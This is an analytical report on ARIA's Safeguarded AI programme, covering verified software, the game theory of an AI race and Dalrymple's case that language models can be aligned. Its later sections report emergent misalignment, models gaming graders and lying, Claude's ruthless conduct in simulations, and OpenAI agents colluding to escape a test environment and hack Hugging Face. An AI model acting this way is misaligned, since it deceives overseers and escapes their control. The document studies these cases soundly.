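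Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that attackers could not exploit mistakes in how the software used memory, which are a common way to take over a computer. They also proved that the software would discard any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender, and that any valid message that reached the quadcopter would eventually reach its motor controller. The attackers had another six weeks, again with the source code, and failed to break in by radio.

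The next test is more relevant to ARIA because it included unverified software. The researchers used seL4, a formally verified microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. It divided the quadcopter's mission computer into two compartments, one for the critical software and the other for ordinary Linux and a camera application. Boeing engineers used a similar setup on an unmanned version of a full-sized helicopter. DARPA then gave the attackers complete control of the Linux compartment. The attackers destroyed the quadcopter's camera application mid-flight, but they could not get out of the compartment or disrupt the flight. In the helicopter tests, the safety pilot noticed no difference in how the aircraft handled.

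This suggests that engineers can protect an existing system by verifying the barriers around its weak parts, without verifying all of it. Government and the defence and commercial industries have since adopted some of the tools, according to DARPA.

Proofs of this kind took a great deal of work. The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. Fisher and colleagues put the work at two person-years for the design and code, 11 for the proof and nine for improving the tools. ARIA's 2026 call gives a higher total of about 27 person-years. Because verification took so much work, few organisations would verify anything but their most important components.

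The guarantees also depended on assumptions. HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access. Its proofs also could not prevent radio jamming, which stops messages from arriving. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), shows how assumptions can fail. When researchers tested compilers with randomly generated programs, they found bugs in CompCert too, both in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. They found none in the verified core after six years of processor time.

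The attackers' failure in HACMS is good evidence, but even skilled people can't try everything in six weeks. Dalrymple had pointed out the same weakness in red-teaming AI models. Proofs and attacks work best together, because attackers can look for false assumptions in the proofs.

### The 2026 cybersecurity call

ARIA combined the two methods in a call published on 20 May 2026. The call offered £20 million, more than twice the budget for the cancelled physical phase. Three to six "blue teams" would each receive about £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build and verify important software, and one independent "red team" would receive £2 million to £3 million to attack it.

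The work runs in eight-week sprints. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component while a red team watches. The red team then attacks it for a week, and the blue team uses the last week to study the results and choose its next target. Teams that started on 1 September 2026 can complete at most eight sprints before the projects end in November 2027. ARIA expected each team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing, so it was counting on AI to do much of the work.

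ARIA also justified returning to verified software this way. People already knew in 2024 that software could be verified, but not that it could be done cheaply. ARIA cited a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, in which general language models wrote verified programs for 82% of the specifications in the language Dafny, but only 27% of those in Lean.

One of the call's six examples of suitable targets is the part of an SSH server that faces the network. Administrators use SSH to control computers remotely, so a bug in it can give an attacker control of millions of machines. ARIA's example was regreSSHion, a 2024 vulnerability that an attacker could trigger by causing an interruption at a precise moment. Tests may never hit that moment, whereas ARIA wants a proof that covers every possible order of events.

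Two other examples would restrict AI systems themselves. In one, an AI agent could use only the files, tools and network connections for which it held an unforgeable permission. In the other, every model output would have to pass a series of checks before it could have any effect. The proof would show that no output could bypass the checks, but not that the checks would recognise a harmful one.

The first deadline was 1 July 2026. ARIA has since accepted blue-team proposals on a rolling basis, and by December it was reviewing them in quarterly batches. By then it had chosen eight cybersecurity projects worth a total of £22 million, slightly exceeding both the call's budget and its maximum of seven teams.

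### Which attacks could verified software stop?

ARIA argued that proofs about software could give defenders a lasting advantage. An attacker who works only by sending data to a computer has to find an input that makes the software do something its designers did not intend. If a proof shows that no such input exists, the attacker cannot succeed this way, however good their AI is.

This applies only to what ARIA called "pure cyber" attacks. The term excludes tricking people into revealing passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, tampering with software before it reaches the customer, and using physical side channels, such as working out a secret key from a chip's power use. ARIA estimated that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. If so, flawless software everywhere would still leave 60–70% of the losses, and probably more once attackers changed their methods.

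The attacks of autumn 2026 show both the need for verified software and its limits. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the fixes, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

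ARIA wants to prevent flaws in software that many organisations share, such as PHP. But Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, because it is easier to write a program and its proof together. Running PHP in a verified compartment, as HACMS did with Linux, would be more realistic than verifying PHP itself. An attacker who exploited a flaw in PHP could still steal any customer data that the website could read, but could not take over the rest of the server.

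Most of the autumn's attacks could have been stopped without verified software. The National Cyber Security Centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A business that leaves known flaws unfixed for months will get more protection from prompt updates than from a new mathematical proof.

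The case for proofs is stronger in critical infrastructure, where operators often depend on old software and can't easily shut down to update it. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting these sectors worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). ARIA asked for components that operators could add without redesigning their systems, which is the right priority if it wants to reduce risk soon. It also planned to judge teams on whether anyone was likely to adopt their work. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs. If a team has taken no steps to deploy or sell its software within a year of finishing, ARIA can make it release the code or reassign the commercial rights.

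### Physical systems as a later aim

ARIA is still interested in power grids and medicines. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann calls cybersecurity the programme's "initial focus" and plans to move towards hardware and cyber-physical systems as the tools improve. Her list of possible applications still includes energy, supply chains and medical devices.

HASH is continuing its supply-chain work in the meantime. In May 2026 it was looking for partners beyond medicines and chemicals and still investing in AI for world-modelling, which it considered important even though ARIA had stopped funding a separate effort. Other physical projects would probably need another call for applications, which Ammann is considering for 2027. The programme is due to finish at the end of that year, so new teams would have less time than SAILS spent on its research before the first pilot.

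## Why did the programme stop counting on international agreement?

Ammann and Dalrymple no longer expected the leading AI developers and governments to agree in time. Ammann gave this only one sentence in the 2026 thesis, judging that timely international consensus on the gatekeeper had become "less likely", so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. For discussion, she referred readers to ARIA's November 2025 interview with Dalrymple, but neither ARIA nor Dalrymple mentioned an agreement in it. Dalrymple explained his own reasons in mid-2026, after stepping down.

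### The 2024 argument for holding back

At first, Dalrymple wanted developers to use superhuman AI only inside systems with mathematical safety guarantees. Once those systems had helped to build good enough defences against rogue AI, meaning AI that does harm outside anyone's control, developers could use superhuman AI freely. But a developer who accepted the temporary limit might lose to one who did not.

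Dalrymple thought a global scientific consensus could solve this problem. Scientists would have to agree that the plan was feasible, that it would lead to adequate defences, that the restricted period would last less than 15 years, and that developers would meanwhile earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could be worth. Holding back could then be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could gain by breaking the agreement as long as the other kept to it.

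His model has two equal players, each of which either holds back or races. What they will do depends on how each player ranks the four possible results:

| Game | A player's ranking, best result first | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Racing alone, both racing, both holding back, holding back alone | Both race, and both prefer this to a joint halt |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Racing alone, both holding back, both racing, holding back alone | Both race, although both would prefer a joint halt |
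| Stag hunt | Both holding back, racing alone, both racing, holding back alone | Either both hold back or both race |

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the middle row with nuclear weapons. Building them costs 1, and a country that builds them alone can take 2 from its rival, so it gains 1 overall and the rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1 and gains nothing. Each country is better off building regardless of what the other does, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had.

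Dalrymple marked three points on a chart of his game. He believed people in 2024 expected the restricted period to last 30 years and to yield 3% of unrestricted AI's value. After a successful programme, they would expect 13 years and 6%. He thought the actual figures would be 10 years and about 20%. Players act on what they believe, so a convincing demonstration in one narrow field could matter far beyond that field.

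### One case worked through

Dalrymple's appendix works out the last of these points, using 16.9% instead of the rounded 20%. Winning the race with unrestricted AI and no accident is worth 1, and an accident is worth 0 to everyone. He discounted future income by 5.33% a year, which was the US central bank's interest rate. At that rate, the first ten years contain about 41% of the value of the whole future, and everything afterwards contains 59%. A player on the restricted path gets 16.9% of the first part and all of the second:

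*0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.66*

The chance of an accident is 0.6% on the restricted path and 50% on the unrestricted one. When both players make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A player that holds back against a racer wins only 5% of the time. The loser of an unrestricted race keeps 10% of the value, while the loser of a restricted one keeps 99%, because the winner is supposed to share. The four payoffs follow:

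- **Both hold back:** accidents and the loser's slightly smaller share barely reduce the 0.66, so each player expects 0.66.
- **Both race:** without an accident, a player gets 1 or 0.1, which averages 0.55. Half the time there is an accident, so each expects about 0.28.
- **Racing alone:** the racer wins 95% of the time but has an accident in half of those cases, which gives 0.475. In the other 5%, it shares in the safe player's success, which adds 0.03. The total is 0.51.
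- **Holding back alone:** a 5% chance of winning gives 0.03. In the other 95%, the player gets 0.1 if there is no accident, which adds 0.05. The total is 0.08.

Holding back together beats racing alone, so this is a stag hunt. The same formulas give these results for all three points:

| Belief | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years, 3% | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Deadlock |
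| 13 years, 6% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.07 | Stag hunt, narrowly |
| 10 years, 16.9% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.08 | Stag hunt |

Dalrymple's stated conditions are slightly too loose for his own model. If the restricted period lasts 15 years and yields 5%, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. At 5%, the period has to be shorter than about 14 years for the game to become a stag hunt. The length of the period matters much more than the earnings. If it lasts ten years, the game is a stag hunt even if developers earn nothing during it.

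Two other assumptions, the accident risk and the discount rate, have a large effect. Dalrymple chose the 50% accident risk as the least confident figure, midway between certain disaster and certain success, and not as a forecast. At a discount rate of 1% a year, which he also considered, even the pessimistic belief in 30 years and 3% produces a stag hunt. The model helps show what an agreement would depend on, but it is weak evidence that one was ever achievable.

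A stag hunt also leaves the players with a problem of trust, because both racing is an equilibrium too. Let q be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is the better choice if:

*0.66q + 0.08(1 − q) > 0.51q + 0.28(1 − q)*

This requires q to be above about 57%. At the middle point, 13 years and 6%, q has to be about 87%. A successful programme would therefore have made an agreement possible but not likely. Dalrymple recognised this in January 2025, when he told the Future of Life Institute that players would have to solve an "assurance dilemma", the problem of knowing whether others were on the same path. He thought that if they solved it, a successful programme could make it rational to delay full superintelligence for about 12 years.

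The programme itself offered little that could build trust between the main rivals. Dalrymple planned workshops and research visits mainly with countries whose researchers do not need British security clearance to work on sensitive subjects, a group that does not include China.

### What had changed by 2026

Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that everything he did from 2022 until 2025 had rested on the premise that he would develop a safe way of using AI, and that international coordination would ensure that everyone with enough computing power used it or an equivalent. He still thought the method was technically possible, but he no longer believed that those with the computing power would choose it.

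#### People fear accidents less

Dalrymple said coordination would be very easy if everyone believed that the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more. But they did not, and he thought the perceived risk had been falling since about 2024. Companies seemed to be getting better at aligning their models, so each side had less to fear from its own AI and relatively more to fear from a rival that secretly broke the rules.

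This lowers the 50% accident risk in the model. Dalrymple's own estimate of the overall danger was 5–8% in January 2026, according to *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, and below 5% by the middle of the year. Those figures cover several kinds of catastrophe, so they don't exactly match the risk in the model. But suppose that both players put the accident risk of racing at 5%. Racing alone is then worth 0.94, holding back together still 0.66, and racing together 0.52. The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, as it does whenever the perceived risk is below about 34% and Dalrymple's other assumptions are unchanged.

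He went further and said that some companies and governments would rather race than have everyone magically slow down, a situation known in game theory as deadlock. In his model, a 5% accident risk produces deadlock only if the restricted period lasts more than about 16 years, but other assumptions make deadlock easier to reach. In the comments on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author noted that deadlock also appears at very low risk if the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing.

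This change damages the 2024 argument more than any other, because it removes the cooperative equilibrium even between players who trust each other completely. However, Dalrymple gave no evidence of what governments believe, and their beliefs can change back. He accepted that a serious accident caused by AI itself, rather than by people misusing it, might still persuade countries to stop.

#### China may be able to make its own chips

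Among the reasons, Dalrymple stressed China's attempt to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the world's only commercial extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Chipmakers need these machines to print the most advanced chips, and the United States has stopped China from buying them.

He cited a December 2025 news report that supports what he said about the project. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), Chinese scientists had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. Asia Times reported that the government was aiming for chips in 2028, though people who knew about the project thought 2030 more realistic.

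Later news suggests that China is making real but slow progress. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China had begun producing its own machines of an older type, while EUV remained years from production. In October a Shanghai start-up showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put the light source three to five years from mass production. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reported that China was still far behind ASML.

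Dalrymple argued that the date hardly mattered because Chinese leaders had enough reason to believe the project would succeed, and this belief alone made them unwilling to slow down. He did not say which part of his model this changed. The 2024 model already gave both players an even chance of winning, so it seems to fit a China with its own chips better than one without them.

The most natural explanation is that the chip shortage had been making restraint attractive to China. Suppose, for illustration, that a player without advanced chips has a 10% chance of winning when both race. Racing together is then worth about 0.10 to that player instead of 0.28. With the other payoffs unchanged, it should hold back if it is at least 9% confident that its rival will too. Once it expects an even chance of winning, it needs to be 57% confident. It is also harder to be confident that a country is holding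 back if it doesn't depend on foreign suppliers who know how many advanced chips it has. Dalrymple pointed out that a government can hide a data centre under a mountain but can't hide a nuclear test.

The shortage may still give the United States and its allies several years to negotiate, and control over ASML's machines might help to start an agreement. But they could not rely on that control to enforce a ten-year agreement to the end, because one signed in 2026 would run until 2036, long after China hopes to be making its own chips.

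Reuters published its report three weeks after ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award, so the report cannot have caused the cancellation, though it may have influenced the 2026 thesis.

#### Open-weight models bring in more players

Open-weight models also weaken the 2024 argument, though Dalrymple did not present them as a reason for giving up on a slowdown. In his model, nobody races if both players hold back, but when developers publish capable models, people outside the agreement can build on them. ARIA gave the public availability of dangerous AI as its reason for moving Applications towards cybersecurity.

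Outsiders reduce the value of holding back together. Suppose an outsider who wins with unrestricted AI leaves both players as badly off as losing a race does in the model, with an expected payoff of 0.05. If the chance of this is above about 25%, each player does better by racing, even if it is sure the other will hold back. This calculation exaggerates the effect because it assumes an outsider never beats a player who races. Turning a published model into one that outperforms the largest companies' systems also takes a lot of computing power, so open weights probably matter more for misuse than for winning the race.

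#### The method was not ready

Even governments willing to agree would have had no finished method to adopt. When Dalrymple proposed his Open Agency Architecture in 2022, he expected it to take 5 to 10 years, so it would be ready between 2027 and 2032. The AI safety advocate Connor Leahy thought 30 to 60 years more likely. By 2026 Dalrymple thought his estimate had been roughly right, but that preventing the deployment of extremely dangerous AI would have required the method to be ready already.

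ARIA's other decisions also ended the work meant to change people's beliefs, which was to demonstrate that a certified AI controller could earn a large profit.

### What does 5–12% of GDP mean?

Dalrymple estimated in mid-2026 that contained AI could safely do tasks with one provably correct answer, and that these tasks account for 5–12% of GDP. This figure measures something different from the 2024 condition of more than 5%, so it doesn't show that the condition was met.

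The 2024 figure is a share of the value that unrestricted AI would create, while the 2026 figure is a share of the whole economy. If tasks with unique answers made up 8% of GDP and AI doubled the output of every task it did, contained AI would add 8% to GDP and unrestricted AI would add 100%, so the share would be 8% on either measure. But if unrestricted AI also made so many discoveries that GDP grew tenfold, a gain of 900%, and contained AI still added only 8%, contained AI's share of the possible gain would be less than 1%.

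The requirement also became stricter. In 2024 a controller had to meet its safety specification, which many different controllers might do. Now the answer has to be unique, which leaves the AI no choice. This may partly explain why the new estimate is lower than the 15% of the economy that Dalrymple mentioned in January 2025 for tasks that people could define formally.

The game in the 2024 model is still a stag hunt if 5% replaces 16.9% and the ten-year period stays the same, so the lower figure does not explain why he gave up on an agreement.

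### Resilience without an agreement

The 2024 plan already included resilience, which developers would use contained AI to build during the restricted years. Ammann kept the plan to build these defences but dropped the waiting period. In the 2026 thesis, societal resilience means that important software, hardware and infrastructure can withstand attacks and failures because AI has helped people build them to a much higher standard.

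This aim has a great practical advantage because it can be achieved piecemeal. A water company that installs a verified firewall gets the protection whether or not its government has signed an international agreement, and whatever other countries do. Ammann hopes to achieve some of this directly through the projects ARIA funds, but expects most of it to come from people who use the tools after the programme ends. She also wants working examples to change what engineers, regulators and standards bodies think is possible. That change would be a modest version of the consensus Dalrymple had wanted, but the rest of the programme no longer depends on consensus.

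Dalrymple had proposed to hold AI back until the risk was acceptable, which gave the plan a clear point at which the danger would be over. The 2026 thesis has no equivalent test for how much resilience is enough, and AI will keep improving while people install the defences. Verified software also does little against some threats, such as an engineered virus.

Better defences may even make a race harder to stop. If they halved the accident risk in Dalrymple's model, from 50% to 25%, two players who both raced would expect 0.41 each instead of 0.28. But a player who raced alone would expect 0.75, more than the 0.66 from holding back together, so the cooperative equilibrium would disappear. Resilience is therefore worth having if the race was going to happen anyway, but if there was still a good chance of an agreement, it has a drawback that Ammann did not discuss.

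Ammann's wider writing is consistent with the new aim. Her *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* describes two ways the arrival of advanced AI could end badly: one party comes to dominate everyone else, or competition slowly erodes what people value. She assumes that AI will advance gradually and that no single party will control it, at least for a time. If so, better defences have time to spread and many organisations can contribute to them.

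### Dalrymple's coalition of aligned AIs

Dalrymple himself has a more ambitious hope, that aligned AIs could form a coalition strong enough to stop rogue AI from causing a catastrophe. He now expects both rogue AIs and many aligned ones, because of how language models learn about human values. He thinks the aligned AIs will be able to work together because they will have similar goals, while each rogue AI will have its own.

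The programme's tools would help the AIs in the coalition trust one another's work. One AI might write an operating system and prove that no program can read another's memory, and the others could check the proof. The coalition could also use proofs to limit what machines do, for example by verifying that an automated factory can make protective masks but not drones.

Dalrymple expects businesses to join the coalition because it will be profitable. Their AI agents would mostly sell ordinary software and services, and spend some of their time on public goods such as verified operating systems. Between 5 and 31 centres of power would govern the coalition, with different cultures and underlying models, so that one company's training mistake could not corrupt the majority. He based that range on an analysis he had done three or four years earlier, which he had never written up and had largely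 forgotten.

Dalrymple admitted that getting started is the weakest part of the plan. His nearest precedent is Moltbook, a website where AI agents could find one another. People rushed to connect their agents, hoping for profitable trades, and many left when none came. The new coalition would face its own stag hunt, since joining brings little benefit until enough others have joined. Dalrymple thinks somebody will get past this by chance because so many people will be trying. He also thinks a coalition able to defend people might be a year or two away.

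AIs are also limited in what they can prove to one another. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but nobody knows how to write a specification for being a good AI, so members could check each other's software with great confidence and still be wrong about each other's intentions.

Dalrymple describes the coalition as a purpose of the programme's current work. In her thesis, Ammann says that AI agents will be the main users of the tools but does not mention a coalition. She is clearly interested in the idea, since she discusses coalitions of humans and AIs, and the use of AI to help people bargain, in the Future of Life Institute's *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes*. The official aim is still safer for ARIA to depend on, because a checked proof about a firewall is just as good if a hostile AI wrote it, whereas the coalition fails if there are too few aligned AIs to form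 it.

### Could countries still agree?

Dalrymple denied that he had given up on cooperation between the United States and China, which he considers much more feasible than most Americans expect. He ruled out an agreement to slow the most advanced AI, but he thinks the two countries could still agree to limit misuse. In one version of his proposal, only vetted organisations would have access to the most capable models. In another, the public could use them through services that block dangerous requests, but developers would stop publishing the weights. Nathan Labenz, who was interviewing him, thought China was already signalling a move in this direction.

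The incentives for this agreement are much better than for a general slowdown. Both countries could go on racing for military and economic advantage, so neither would have to give up much. A government that allows a dangerous model to be published also makes it available to criminals at home, so it has a reason to prevent publication whatever the other country does. Cheating would be easy to spot because publishing a model's weights is a public act. However, the agreement would not remove copies that people had already downloaded or stop developers in other countries from publishing their own models.

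Others still want a full halt. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a prominent book on the dangers of superintelligence, argued in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment that ever more powerful AI will lead to human extinction unless countries quickly act together. In Dalrymple's model, much depends on whether governments believe Soares. If both players put the accident risk of racing above about 93%, each does better by holding back even if the other races, so neither needs to trust the other. The two men therefore disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is, and only secondarily about diplomacy.

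## Did a more hopeful view of aligning language models drive the changes?

Greater hope about alignment, the problem of training AI systems to have good aims, was only part of the reason for the changes. Dalrymple became far more hopeful about alignment during 2025, which changed what he thought the toolkit was for and may have influenced his decision to step down. But his reasons for cancelling the machine-learning award, and ARIA's for moving Applications to cybersecurity, do not depend on that optimism. Ammann's 2026 thesis does not adopt it.

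### How Dalrymple changed his mind

Dalrymple started out as an optimist. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, when he was eight, and assumed for the next 10 or 15 years that extremely intelligent machines would also be wise. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that played the board game Go, changed his mind. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had trained partly on records of human games, but AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself and became the stronger player. Dalrymple realised that an AI might acquire dangerous abilities in the same way, without absorbing any human values. When he went over this history with Vals in January 2026, he dated the change to AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 but drew much the same lesson.

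He then turned to philosophy for a few years, partly as a researcher at Oxford. He wanted to express wisdom as a loss function, the score a learning algorithm uses to adjust a model, but could not find a way. So he went back to formal methods and containment, which led to the Open Agency Architecture and then to ARIA. Safeguarded AI was a plan for a world in which nobody knew how to train an AI to be good.

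In 2022 he put the probability of an AI catastrophe above 70%. In late 2024 he was still discouraging people from investigating language models through long conversations, in case the models distorted their judgement. In January 2026, writing as davidad, he recalled this in *Dialogue*, a debate with Gabriel Alfour, an AI safety campaigner who wants a long slowdown.

Whenever new language models came out, Dalrymple tested whether they were becoming wise. He thought they were not, up to and including OpenAI's o3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both released in the spring of 2025, were the first he thought were heading in the right direction. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. He still considered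 that risk unacceptable.

That same month he warned the public that the world "may not have time" to prepare for AI's dangers (Milmo, 2026, *Humanity 'may not have time' to prepare for risks posed by AI*). He expected AI to outcompete people in everything they need to do to keep control of civilisation. This is compatible with his lower estimate because he does not think that losing control means extinction. By mid-2026 he thought that biological humans would inevitably lose power gradually, and that this was not necessarily bad.

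His estimate was then below 5%, and he divided it into five possibilities of roughly 1% each:

- he is wrong that AI tends to become wise;
- solar farms take the land that people need to grow food;
- someone uses AI to make a catastrophic biological weapon;
- two powerful but violent coalitions go to war;
- a country attacks because it overestimates its military AI.

Only the first is directly a failure of his argument about alignment. He also saw a 20–30% chance of a dystopian concentration of power that falls short of catastrophe, so he was less hopeful overall than his estimate for catastrophe alone would imply. He said that a better-coordinated humanity should pause for about 12 years and reduce the risk to around 2%. The sample specification in his 2024 thesis had allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance that an AI controller would harm someone, and a 5% chance of catastrophe is 500 times as high.

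### Why he thinks language models can be good

Dalrymple has explained his reasoning in several conversations rather than in one paper. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Language models learn what people mean by good and bad from human writing, before anyone trains them to achieve goals.
2. Different kinds of good behaviour are connected inside a model, and so are different kinds of bad behaviour.
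3. Rewarding good judgement therefore improves a model's character in general, while rewarding it only for passing tests makes its character worse.
4. Customers do not want badly behaved models, so companies will correct their mistakes in training.
5. Once models are good enough, they will become better as they take over more of the work of improving themselves.

#### Learning from human writing

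Unlike AlphaGo Zero, whose training included nothing about people, a modern language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including laws, novels and arguments about ethics. Dalrymple thinks this gives it most of the information it needs to become good.

He describes the process in terms of a basin of attraction. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, and he thinks a model with roughly the right values will similarly move towards better ones as it reflects on them. The basin is tiny compared with the space of all possible minds, and he thinks it would be almost impossible to get a model into it using rewards alone. Human writing solves that problem by giving the model a good starting point.

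Others agree with part of this. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough, told Transformer that models now understand human values "fairly innately". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that models acquire many humanlike motivations from this stage of training.

There is strong evidence that models understand human values. A model could hardly follow a written instruction to be harmless without some idea of what harm is. But a successful fraudster also understands honesty well, so understanding doesn't show that a model will act on what it knows.

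Dalrymple also makes the bolder claim that goodness is a "natural abstraction", a concept that very different minds would discover independently, and that language models came to grasp it somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He compares such a model to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in exams. The student's mistakes are different from those of someone who has memorised the formulas, and practice is more likely to correct them.

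#### A direction between good and evil

His main experimental evidence is a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. When they then asked it about unrelated subjects, some of its answers praised Nazis or recommended that AI enslave humanity. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

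In one control, the researchers used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user needed it for a computer security class. The wider misbehaviour disappeared. The model trained on the original requests seems to have learned both to write bad code and to be the kind of assistant that would secretly give it to someone, which would explain why it behaved badly in other ways too.

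In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined how this happens inside a model, which the experiment alone does not show. They found a pattern of internal activity, associated with a "toxic persona", that strongly controlled the effect. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

Dalrymple infers that models have a natural internal direction running from evil to good, and that each part of their training pushes them one way or the other. He thinks human writing is good on balance and pushes models slightly towards good, and that further training in almost any virtue should push them further. He said this was fairly obvious once researchers had shown that the effect worked towards evil.

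His inference isn't obvious, because one dishonest act may reveal more about someone's character than one honest act does, and later work gives it mixed support. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did documents explaining Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why. But training models directly on cases like those in the test improved their scores on it without improving their results in separate audits.

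In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If strengthening any one virtue also strongly reinforced the others, as Dalrymple supposes, such narrow changes should be much less common. The most reasonable reading is that good behaviour can spread widely when training teaches the reasons behind it, but that companies can't count on this.

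#### What training rewards

Dalrymple blames dishonesty in models mainly on reinforcement learning that rewards them for passing tests, even by deception. He called o3 "a pathological liar" and thought it had received too much of this training. He contrasted it with Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied more on AI judges applying written principles.

The mechanism is plausible, but comparing two models is weak evidence for it. The models came from different companies and differed in data, size and instructions as well as rewards. Dalrymple also considered Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 steps in the wrong direction, though he thought Claude had recovered with Fable 5.

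A harder case for him is Claude's behaviour in business simulations run by the company Andon Labs. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, said that Claude had been ruthless while OpenAI's models played fairly. Dalrymple blamed a technique called inoculation prompting, though he said he could not prove it. During training, Anthropic tells Claude that it is in a test and that breaking the rules is helpful, so that Claude does not come to see itself as bad when it cheats. This resembles the control in which a request for insecure code came from a security class. Dalrymple thinks the technique has taught Claude that rules do not matter in simulations. If he is right, a well-meant method made one of the models he most admires less trustworthy whenever it believes it is being tested.

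Other experts fear the same mechanism but reach the opposite conclusion. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Dalrymple and Christiano therefore disagree more about whether companies will stop bad training in time than about its effects.

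#### Market pressure

Dalrymple expects companies to stop because "a misaligned product doesn't sell". He thinks they have already learned from o3 that too much reinforcement learning spoils a model's personality, and that they are putting more effort into training models on text instead.

Customers can reject a model only for faults they notice. A programmer will soon give up on a model that invents test results, but can't know to avoid one that would behave badly in a situation that has not yet arisen. Dalrymple's reply is that a model with seriously bad aims would also show them in everyday use, as o3 did. The market argument is therefore only as strong as the evidence that bad aims show up in this way. He accepted that if a model's abilities suddenly advanced faster than its values, that would be "a completely different story".

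Even a fault that customers rarely notice could matter a great deal. Labenz suggested that AI might soon do three months of work from one request, with perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of actively trying to harm the user along the way. Dalrymple agreed that this might happen, but thought that groups of agents would contain the damage. Suppose that 20 agents work together and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning against the user on a given day. If their failures are independent, the chance that a majority of at least 11 does so on the same day is:

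*C(20, 11) × (1/1,000)^11 ≈ 1.7 × 10^−28*

That is effectively zero. But if all 20 are copies of one model and react to the same situation in the same way, the chance could be as high as 1 in 1,000. A thousand such groups would have about one majority betrayal a day. Dalrymple thought that giving the agents different instructions would probably make them different enough, and that using different models would help further.

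An incident in 2026 suggests that this may be too optimistic. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents worked together to break out of their test environment and hack the website Hugging Face, exchanging tens of thousands of messages. One incident doesn't show how common such behaviour is, but it is clear evidence that agents can fail together.

#### Improving themselves

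The most speculative part of the argument concerns AI that improves itself. Dalrymple is a moral realist: he thinks some moral claims are true whatever anybody believes. He expects sufficiently intelligent minds to discover these truths, and to find that cooperation, honesty and respect for diversity are also the best strategy in a universe with many other minds. He sees this as his fundamental disagreement with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. On his account, Yudkowsky believes that a superintelligence could pursue almost any goal, so there is no reason to expect it to correct its values as it becomes smarter.

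The experiments on emergent misalignment don't depend on moral realism, because a model could have a direction that matches what humans call good even if there were no moral facts. But if AI is going to develop far beyond human ideas of goodness, the experiments provide much less reassurance, and Dalrymple has to rely more on his philosophy.

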